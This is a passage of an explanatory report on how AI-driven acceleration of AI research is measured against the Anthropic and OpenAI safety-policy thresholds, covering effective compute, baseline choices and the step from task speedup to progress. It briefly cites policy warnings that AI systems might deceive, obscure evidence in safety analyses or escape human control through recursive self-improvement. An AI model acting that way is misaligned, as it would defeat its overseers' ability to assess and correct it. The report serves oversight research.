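# Measuring AI-driven acceleration of AI progress against "years into months" thresholds

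## What the acceleration thresholds say

An acceleration threshold is a level in an AI developer's safety policy that depends on how fast AI is improving. Anthropic would treat its threshold as met if, among other conditions, two years' worth of AI progress happened in one year. OpenAI has a similar threshold, which would require a new generation of models to arrive in a fifth of the time that such a step took in 2024. Both companies have tied stronger safeguards to these thresholds. Applying them therefore requires measuring the pace of AI progress, deciding what pace would count as normal, and working out how much of any difference comes from AI systems doing AI research.

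An acceleration threshold is a type of capability threshold. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of AI capability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards would leave meaningfully more risk and the developer would need to upgrade them. Most such thresholds concern what one model can help one person do, such as whether it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. A developer can at least test a model on tasks of that kind, but no comparable test exists for the pace of AI progress, because pace is a property of a whole research effort over months or years.

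### Why speed counts as a danger

AI systems can do part of the work of AI research and development (AI R&D), including writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Better AI could speed up the research that produces further improvements, creating a feedback loop usually called recursive self-improvement.

Developers argue for safeguards mostly because oversight could fall behind AI progress. Speed alone is not an obvious reason for them, since faster progress also brings the benefits of AI sooner. When Anthropic added an AI R&D threshold in October 2024, it warned that rapid and unpredictable advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that automated AI research could make every other threat on its list, including biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems, develop very quickly. OpenAI's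 *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes much the same argument, that new capabilities and risks might emerge faster than current oversight could identify and mitigate them, and that humans might lose control of the AI system itself.

OpenAI returned to the point in a September 2026 blog post. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company argued that people could lose practical control over AI development if AI systems took over more of the research and humans could no longer follow it. OpenAI also said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet.

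### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Saying that AI is progressing twice as fast requires a measure of progress. Anthropic first chose effective compute as that measure.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. Models improve when developers spend more of it, and they also improve when researchers find better algorithms and data, so that the same amount of computing yields a better model. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. If a model of a given quality takes a third as much compute to train this year as it did last year, algorithmic progress is 3x a year. Effective compute puts both kinds of improvement on one scale:

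effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained from better algorithms and data

Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as a performance gain equal to that from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. It acknowledged that the concept was fairly new, that it was an open research question how to track it, and that another metric might replace it.

A developer that triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency within a year grows its effective compute 9x. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81x, so "twice as fast" means growing 81x in one year, which is the square of the original yearly factor. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of 81 is twice the logarithm of 9.

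Anthropic's 2025 testing schedule illustrates why the pace matters to safety staff. The company committed to comprehensively assessing a model once effective compute had grown 4x or six months of other improvements had accumulated, and ideally to finish within about a month. Effective compute grows 4x in a little under five months at the rate Anthropic then assumed, about 35x a year. If the pace doubled, 4x growth would take about ten weeks, and a month of testing would take up more than two fifths of that time.

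### Anthropic's wording from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's October 2024 AI R&D threshold covered AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. AI R&D-5 was for models that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

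Anthropic set a quantitative threshold for AI R&D-5. The level would apply if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was on course to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. In a footnote, Anthropic estimated growth in an average year at about 35x by multiplying 4.2x for training compute, 2.8x for more efficient algorithms, and 3x for post-training enhancements, which are improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Two years of growth at 35x give 1,225x, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x.

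The figures are somewhat less precise than they look. The estimates for compute and algorithms rest on published research, but Anthropic called the 3x for post-training an informal estimate, and it accounts for nearly a third of the total on a logarithmic scale. Squaring the yearly total to get the threshold magnifies any error. If post-training had contributed 2x a year instead of 3x, the average year would have been about 24x and the threshold about 550x, roughly half of Anthropic's figure.

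The numerical test also did not require AI to be the cause. The level was for AI that could "cause" an acceleration, but an enormous surge in spending on chips would have met the figure too. This was very unlikely, since compute would have had to grow well over 100x in a year with the other two factors unchanged, but it shows that the test only loosely measured what it was meant to detect.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced on its public page about the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the lower of the two levels (Anthropic, 2026). It conceded that the level was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite of the policy, followed two weeks later and defined the acceleration threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

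Readers noticed that this phrase could refer either to AI that doubled the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities or to AI that doubled researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, effective 2 April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant aggregate capabilities. On its policy page, Anthropic presented the change as a clarification that left the substance largely alone, but in the policy document's changelog it wrote that the new wording involved "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

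Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, revised the threshold again, partly to clarify that a constant or slowing overall rate of progress does not meet it, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its three rewordings in five months seem to support that.

Version 3.4 no longer includes the fixed historical period and accompanying figure from the 2025 text. The comparison now depends on what Anthropic would expect and what it has observed.

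### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic's general concern is AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. It lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D, because current systems are probably strongest there and because it finds that field easier to assess.

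There are two independent ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of competitive. This substitution test doesn't consider speed, and it can be met without Anthropic actually replacing anyone.

The other is an acceleration test, which has several conditions that must all hold:

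- Anthropic observes, or expects, double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
- The rate is double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such contributions. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity.
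- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

These conditions set different standards of proof. A forecast is enough for the rate of progress, so Anthropic could in principle declare the threshold met before any doubling appears in the data. The causal claim only has to be "plausible", a low bar that a company might well clear if it doubled its compute while automating its engineering. The condition about further acceleration is harder to meet because it requires a judgement about the future that no past measurement can settle. The comparison with two rates also makes the threshold harder to meet. Progress has to be double the higher of the two, so a very fast period before AI began to contribute would permanently raise the bar.

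The rate in question is the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, with no single score specified as its measure. Anthropic uses effective compute to explain what "double" means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a normal year, effective compute grows 9x, and double the rate of progress would be something like 81x in a year. Anthropic offers these figures only as illustrations, and a year earlier it had estimated the baseline at 35x, so it would be a mistake to treat 81x as the threshold.

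In the same footnote, Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress. Suppose AI doubles every researcher's output and, generously, that this doubles algorithmic progress, from 3x a year to 9x. Compute still grows 3x, because the supply of chips and money does not depend on how fast researchers work. The effective scale-up is 3 × 9 = 27x, or one and a half years of normal progress in a year. To reach 81x, which is two years of normal progress, with compute growing as before, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27x. Since 27 is 3 cubed, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its normal rate.

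Even the generous assumption may fail in practice. Researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as time to design them, so a doubled staff sharing the same machines would spend part of its time waiting for them.

### OpenAI's Critical level

In version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI lists AI self-improvement as one of three areas in which it tracks the risk of severe harm, and sets two levels for it, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. Critical means recursive self-improvement, defined as fully automated AI R&D, and OpenAI gives two indicators for it, either of which is sufficient.

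OpenAI's leading indicator, which should appear before the acceleration does, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. It resembles Anthropic's substitution test, but with a higher bar for quality and no condition on cost. The lagging indicator, which appears only once the acceleration is under way, is a model causing a generational improvement in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace sustainable for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its reasoning model o1 to its successor o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 rate.

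OpenAI's threshold requires a fivefold speedup, while Anthropic's acceleration test requires a twofold one. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's threshold would be triggered too late. The two numbers are not on the same scale, though, because OpenAI counts the calendar time between model generations and illustrates a generation with a single pair of models, o1 and o3. A developer that released smaller updates more often could appear to speed up without any change in the underlying progress, unless somebody checked that each update was as large as the step from o1 to o3. On the other hand, OpenAI's baseline is simple because it is what happened in 2024, so nobody has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

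Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning R&D, one for acceleration and one for full automation. The 2025 version of the acceleration level required AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, without specifying how many times faster.

OpenAI's text may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dates back to 2023. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, and no replacement had appeared in the news by early December 2026. OpenAI's 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI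 risk*, covers safeguards at each stage from research to release. Until a new version appears, the April 2025 wording is the one to measure against.

### What happens when a threshold is met

On paper, OpenAI's consequence is more severe. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at the High level. At Critical, it would "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The halt would therefore last until OpenAI has written that standard and, presumably, met it.

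OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model to reach a Critical level, in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework prescribes the same halt there as for self-improvement, but the post also announced stronger safeguards for Astra's release. A Critical designation therefore need not keep a model off the market. A model designated Critical for self-improvement might also be released, though the safeguards would have to be quite different.

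The consequences Anthropic attaches to crossing a threshold have become more conditional over time. Under the 2025 policy, AI R&D-5 required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, meaning protection against theft of the model by state-level attackers, and Anthropic expected that it might need something stronger. It also expected to require an affirmative case, a written argument that it had identified the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic already said then that it might lower the requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

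Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI-development activity with AI systems searching them for problems, systematic assessments of Claude's alignment, and published Risk Reports with outside review. Some of this work does not depend on reaching the threshold, and Anthropic says the security research projects were already under way in April 2026.

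The industry-wide recommendation is more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that not even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, or teams backed by top-tier states could use or steal its models to make catastrophe significantly more likely, and that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard unilaterally.

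That leaves a few firm obligations. Anthropic calls a model that meets the threshold "highly capable", and if a Risk Report covers such a model but omits information that an outside safety researcher would need, Anthropic must put the report through a full external review. The company has also promised to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race between developers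 with uneven safeguards, which seems the more likely case. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but this is a statement of intent rather than a promise.

A finding that the threshold has been met would therefore stop little by itself, but it would change what Anthropic has to explain to outsiders, and it would be hard to make quietly. In November 2026, an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether Anthropic had reached the doubling.

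### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Public claims about AI speeding up AI research often give a single multiple, such as "3x" or "5x", without making clear what has become faster. Such a multiple can refer to at least four different quantities. A hypothetical research team illustrates the differences.

Task speedup is how many times faster people do one kind of task with AI than without it. If the team's programming takes a fifth of the time with AI, the task speedup for programming is 5.

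Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the research staff's effective output across all their tasks. If programming used to fill 40% of the team's hours, and AI cuts that to 8% but does nothing for the other 60%, the old workload now takes 68% of the time, so the labour uplift is about 1.5. OpenAI's High level, which imagines an assistant for every researcher, is closest to a claim about labour uplift.

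Algorithmic speedup is the rate of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, divided by a chosen baseline rate. It will often be smaller than the labour uplift, because experiments need computing power, which the staff's extra output does not supply. If the speedup is 1.3 for this team, algorithmic efficiency that used to grow 3x a year now grows about 4.2x a year.

The acceleration factor is the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities divided by the baseline rate. If compute keeps growing 3x a year, the team's effective scale-up rises from 9x to about 12.5x a year. On a logarithmic scale, this is an acceleration factor of 1.15, or nearly fourteen months of baseline progress in a year.

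The figures for the team are made up, and other assumptions would shrink the first number by a different amount. But Anthropic's acceleration test requires the acceleration factor to reach 2, and a company whose programmers work five times as fast could be very close to that threshold or far from it.

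## Choosing the baseline rate

An acceleration factor is a ratio, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the current pace. "Normal" progress can mean either a past rate or a no-AI counterfactual. A past rate is the observed pace in some period before AI systems did much of the research. The no-AI counterfactual is the pace that would occur now if researchers had no advanced AI tools. The two are equal only if the other drivers of progress, including growth in computing power, growth in staff and the supply of good ideas, continue as before.

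### How a steady trend can hide a doubling

A hypothetical developer's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 3x a year in the baseline period, so its effective compute grew 9x a year. Since then, chips have become scarcer and its researchers have used up the easier ideas, so without AI each factor would now grow only about 1.7x a year. AI helps the researchers improve algorithmic efficiency 5.2x a year instead.

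| | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 3x | 3x | 9x |
| Now, without AI | 1.7x | 1.7x | 3x |
| Now, with AI | 1.7x | 5.2x | 9x |

Effective compute still grows 9x a year, so the acceleration factor relative to the past rate is 1. Relative to the counterfactual rate of 3x a year, the factor is 2, because growing 9x would take two years at that rate. A log-scale chart of the developer's progress would show a straight line throughout.

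Ideas getting harder to find can produce the same effect without a shortage of chips. Suppose each tripling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research work as the one before. A lab that raises its research output by half every year then achieves one tripling a year. If it stops hiring and has no AI, the next tripling takes a year and a half, and the one after that takes two and a quarter years. If AI tools instead raise the same staff's output by half each year, the lab still achieves one tripling a year. By the second of these triplings, algorithmic progress is 2.25 times as fast as it would be without AI, even though the trend has not changed.

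Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly argues that in the real baseline years, steady growth in hiring and compute made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. On this account, developers had to keep adding people and machines to maintain the past rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

The past rate can also be lower than the counterfactual rate. If growth in compute jumped from 3x to 9x a year while AI raised algorithmic progress from 3x to 9x, effective compute would grow 81x, which is double the past rate. Without AI it would still have grown 27x, so the acceleration factor against the counterfactual would be only about 1.3. Neither this developer nor the one in the table would meet Anthropic's current test, which requires a doubling against both baselines. Cotra paraphrases the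 test using only the past rate. Under that version, the developer in the table would still fail, but whether the developer with the compute boom passed would depend on what caused the doubling.

### Anthropic's July 2026 ruling

In July 2026 Anthropic ruled that a case like the one in the table does not cross its threshold. It reasoned that if a slowdown from other causes kept offsetting AI's contribution, there could be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic intends the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and progress at a steady rate doesn't look much like that.

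The ruling also makes practical sense because nobody can observe the counterfactual. To estimate it, a company would have to ask its researchers how long their work would take without AI, or take the tools away from some of them and measure how long they take. The counterfactual also changes as people come to depend on their tools. Programmers would work far more slowly without compilers, which translate their code into instructions for the machine, but nobody regards this as a sign of runaway progress. Almost any tool could meet a threshold based only on the counterfactual if it was useful enough and people relied on it for long enough.

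The argument for the opposite choice is that the safeguards are meant to reduce danger, and some of that danger comes from how much of the research AI systems do, whatever the pace. Anthropic's policy warns that, at this threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be very capable of deception and of obscuring evidence. The developer in the table above gets two thirds of its algorithmic progress, on a logarithmic scale, from AI, so it has about as much reason to be suspicious of a safety analysis written by AI as a developer whose overall progress has doubled.

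The offset might also be temporary. Growth in compute can only slow until it stops, but AI's contribution could keep increasing, and the flat trend would then turn upwards. By that time AI would already be doing most of the work, so the company would get its warning late. Anthropic's reasoning holds only if the slowdown keeps pace with the speedup, and judging whether it will requires forecasting two trends that nobody can yet measure separately with much accuracy.

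The ruling seems defensible for a threshold about runaway acceleration, but it doesn't cover automation at a steady pace. Anthropic's other test, whether its models could replace all its researchers, would cover full automation at that pace, but not a company where AI does half or two thirds of the research. A threshold for the share of research that AI carries out could cover that case. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards.

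### Which years count as normal

If the baseline is a past rate of progress, someone still has to choose the period it is measured over. Three have been proposed so far. Anthropic originally used 2018 to 2024 and now uses the fastest stretch of at least three model generations, while OpenAI chose 2024 alone.

A capability index can be used to compare some of these choices. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On its arbitrary scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

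Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examines 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch fitted two straight lines that meet at a single breakpoint to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record. The best fit put the breakpoint at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which gives a slope ratio of 1.85. Epoch describes this as an acceleration of about 90%.

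The estimate is much less certain than the exact date suggests. Epoch resampled its data and refitted the lines many times, and 90% of the slope ratios fell between 1.3 and 3.1. The breakpoint could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines beat a single line in 80% to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on the statistical criterion. Epoch did not test a smooth exponential curve, so progress may have sped up gradually, without a break. Epoch also found a smaller acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, in METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them.

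Single years give even more varied baselines. In Epoch's table, the record score rose 7 points in 2023, 16.5 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. All of the 2023 rise came from one model, GPT-4, in March. Against a 2023 baseline, 2024 would have qualified as a doubling, yet OpenAI treats 2024 as normal.

Averaging over three generations smooths out some of these jumps, but Anthropic's policy does not define a generation. If only the main version numbers count, the three generations could be Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, whose ECI scores rose by about 13 points a year. If smaller releases count, they could be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose scores rose by about 17 points a year. The uncertainty in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score alone means the second figure could be anywhere from 12 to 20.

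| Baseline | ECI points a year | Twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Record score, 2023 | 7 | 14 |
| Record score, trend before April 2024 | 8.3 | 17 |
| Claude 2 to Claude Opus 4 | 13 | 26 |
| Record score, trend after April 2024 | 15.5 | 31 |
| Record score, 2024 | 16.5 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 | 34 |

These figures assume that a point means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. They may also change, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a 4 November 2026 report on moving the index to a Bayesian model. Even so, the highest bar is more than twice the lowest.

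Anthropic's original period, 2018 to 2024, is missing from the table because Epoch had only two usable models from 2019 and 2020. The effect of using that period can be seen in effective compute. Growth of 35x a year, Anthropic's estimate of normal in 2025, would count as 1.6 times normal if the baseline were the 9x a year in its 2026 illustration.

### A near-doubling from a new training method

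The 2024 change in slope roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted later data that had not been used in the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions for these three came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted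 individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, built from a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break in the trend.

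The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because software can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, which matters for Anthropic's threshold because it concerns capabilities overall.

The first reasoning model in Epoch's table, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the best estimate of the breakpoint and a few weeks after the end of its 90% interval. This gap probably arose because Epoch required its two lines to meet. If scores jumped in the autumn and then rose more steeply, lines that must meet will bend too early. The cause of the faster progress is still uncertain, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering and longer written reasoning within the same few months,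 and Epoch's data cannot separate these changes.

None of the three requires AI systems to do AI research. A near-doubling in the pace of progress can apparently come from people finding a better way to train models, so a doubling alone is weak evidence of automation. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's assessment, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's recent speedup but cannot explain why it has lasted. The earlier speedup is a reason to be careful with that argument, because it had lasted twenty months when Epoch's data ended and seems to have come mostly from a new approach to training.

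Whether the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 should count as normal depends on what drove it and whether that can continue. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that this growth was an aberration. If it came from scaling up reinforcement learning, the pace would depend on how long developers could keep scaling, which the post estimates is probably not much more than another year. If it came mainly from using more computing power when answering, as the philosopher Toby Ord has argued, progress would soon return to its pre-2024 rate. In that case, a baseline drawn from 2024 and 2025 would be too high.

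METR has raised the opposite concern about much the same years. Its assessment of Anthropic used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, but METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). If so, part of any later speedup would be a return to normal.

### How uncertain algorithmic progress is

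Effective compute may not be a firmer baseline than benchmark scores, because it depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress, which nobody observes directly. Researchers make this estimate by comparing models from different dates that perform equally well and calculating how much less compute the newer ones needed. They often have to guess the compute, since developers of leading models rarely publish it.

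Anthropic's 2025 figure is based on an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023, relating each one's error in predicting text to its size, amount of training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8x reduction each year. Their 95% interval for the halving time ran from about 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3x a year down to 1.8x. The fast end of that interval has about 2.8 times as many halvings per year as the slow end.

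Later estimates are higher and cover a wider range. In December 2025, Epoch put algorithmic progress at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated 16x to 60x a year for catch-up progress. This is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached. Catch-up progress may well be faster than progress at the frontier, because latecomers can learn from stronger models and train on their output. It is therefore not quite the right baseline for an acceleration threshold.

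The size of the range matters more for a threshold than it might for other purposes. Suppose a developer could establish beyond doubt that its effective compute had grown 81x this year, and that training compute grew 3x a year in the baseline period. The acceleration factor would still depend on the estimate of past algorithmic progress:

| Past algorithmic progress, per year | Past growth in effective compute | Acceleration factor of an 81x year |
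|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3x | 4.0 |
| 3x | 9x | 2.0 |
| 6x | 18x | 1.5 |
| 16x | 48x | 1.1 |
| 50x | 150x | 0.9 |

Depending on the baseline chosen from Epoch's range, the same year's progress could count as a fourfold acceleration or a slight slowdown. The pace of progress could also double over time without leaving the range, if it started at or below about 7x a year. Doubling the pace squares the annual multiplier, so 3x a year would become 9x and 6x would become 36x, both below the range's upper limit of 50x.

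Some of this uncertainty cancels out if researchers use one method throughout. If a method overstates progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, by the same proportion before and after a given date, the ratio of the two rates is still correct. Mixing methods is much riskier. Someone who took 3x a year from Ho and colleagues as the past rate and 16x a year from Scher as the present one would find that algorithmic progress had become 2.5 times as fast, even though only the method had changed.

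Even a consistent method may be unreliable if the gain from a new algorithm depends on model size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested important innovations from those years in small models, which accounted for less than 10x of the gain, and estimated that untested innovations would add less than another 10x. Scaling experiments explained much of the rest. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the older LSTM design that grew with compute. This change accounted for most of the efficiency gain they could explain.

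Compute and algorithms are therefore harder to separate than the formula for effective compute suggests. Suppose the advantage of a new design doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer that scales up its compute tenfold over two years will measure an extra 1.4x a year of algorithmic progress without inventing anything. If its compute then grows more slowly, measured algorithmic progress will also fall, even if its researchers have as many good ideas as before. Someone trying to isolate the effect of AI on research could mistake either change for a change in the researchers' productivity.

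### Growing staff and earlier help from AI

A counterfactual has to include an assumption about hiring. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and AI tools give them a labour uplift of 2, so they do the work of 200. Taking the tools away would halve the company's research output. But if the company had never had AI, it might have hired another 50 people by now, and the fair comparison would be with 150. AI would then have raised research output by a third rather than doubled it. The baseline in Anthropic's policy is the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions, and the policy does not specify whether that rate includes the extra hiring.

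The same problem arises with compute. Anthropic's 2025 baseline included 4.2x annual growth in training compute. A company that assumes this growth would have continued gets a faster counterfactual rate of progress than one that assumes chips or money would have run short, so two analysts could agree on what AI had contributed and still disagree about the acceleration factor.

Another problem with recent baselines is that researchers were already using AI in those years. The ECI record rose 15.5 points a year after April 2024. Nobody has measured how much AI tools contributed, but suppose they made progress 20% faster. The rate without AI would then have been about 13 points a year, and doubling it would require 26 points a year rather than 31. A company that measured double the recent rate would be progressing 2.4 times as fast as without AI. Using a recent baseline therefore tends to delay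 a finding that the threshold has been met.

An older baseline reflects less help from AI, but it predates reasoning models, so gains from the new training method behind them would count towards the doubling. A more recent baseline excludes those gains but reflects more help from AI. OpenAI's choice of 2024 is a compromise, because reasoning models had arrived by then and AI tools were probably contributing less to research than they did later.

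Moving the baseline forward every year would be worse than either. If AI sped up progress by 30% a year, each year would look only 30% faster than the last, even though the pace after three years would be 2.2 times the original. Anthropic avoids this by excluding periods with "significant AI contributions" from the past rate. It does not define how large a contribution must be to count as significant, so deciding when the baseline period ended still requires judgement.

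## How faster tasks turn into faster progress

Even with an agreed baseline, someone still has to estimate the current rate of progress, and most of the evidence about AI's contribution concerns single tasks. A company may know that its programmers write code several times as fast as before. Its acceleration factor is three steps away from that figure:

task speedup → labour uplift → algorithmic speedup → acceleration factor

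The speedup usually shrinks at each step from faster tasks to faster progress, for a different reason each time. Suppose a hypothetical lab's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew 3x a year before AI began to help. AI now makes 60% of its researchers' work ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 40%.

### From task speedup to labour uplift

Amdahl's law gives the labour uplift when a share p of the original working time goes s times as fast:

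labour uplift = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example lab, a project that used to take 100 hours now takes 46, of which 40 are unassisted work and 6 are assisted, so the labour uplift is about 2.2. If the assisted part took no time at all, the project would still take 40 hours, and the uplift would be 2.5. Better AI can't get past that limit unless it helps with other tasks too. If AI made 90% of the work ten times as fast, the uplift would be 5.3.

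The value of p depends on when someone measures it. Assisted work used to take 60 hours out of 100 but now takes 6 out of 46, or 13%. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that coding takes up a shrinking part of staff time at AI companies as AI automates it. An analyst who surveyed the lab today and put 13% into the formula would get an uplift of 1.13 and conclude that AI hardly mattered. If q is today's share, the correct formula is (1 − q) + q × s, which gives 2.2 again. The 1.13 is the further uplift from another tenfold speedup on the same tasks.

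How quickly p rises depends on which tasks AI learns to do next. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI tried to estimate this from METR's time horizon. The estimate assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Human completion times on 96 METR tasks then imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needed people (plausibly between roughly 30% and 73%). One doubling would raise the example lab's p from 60% to 84%, and the limit on its labour uplift from 2.5 to about 6. METR's horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so on this estimate p would rise very quickly.

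The assumption is strong, though. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, and a model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Wiblin thinks that messy, long-running parts of AI research could lag behind software engineering by many years. In that case, p would rise quickly at first and then stall.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the lab wants the same mix of work as before. In practice people do more of whatever has become cheap, such as running extra analyses or testing ideas they would once have skipped. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, meaning how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If σ is that elasticity and researchers divide their time well, then

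labour uplift = [(1 − p) + p × s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

The formula reduces to Amdahl's law at an elasticity of 0 and to s^p at an elasticity of 1. With a task speedup of 10, the example lab's labour uplift is 2.2 at an elasticity of 0, 3.1 at 0.61 (the value in Tadepalli's main calculation), and 4.0 at 1.

Reallocation also makes task speedups easy to overstate. Suppose AI produces an analysis in an hour that would have taken a person a day. This saves the difference only if someone would otherwise have done the analysis by hand. If it had been worth a day's work, the lab would probably have done it already.

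### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a July note (METR, 2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked out what this might mean for labour uplift. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

Kwa started from the quantity of code rather than the speed of writing it. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that each new line is worth as much as an old one, and that AI does nothing for the rest of the job. With an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, labour uplift is the increase in code output raised to the power of coding's share of the time:

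labour uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

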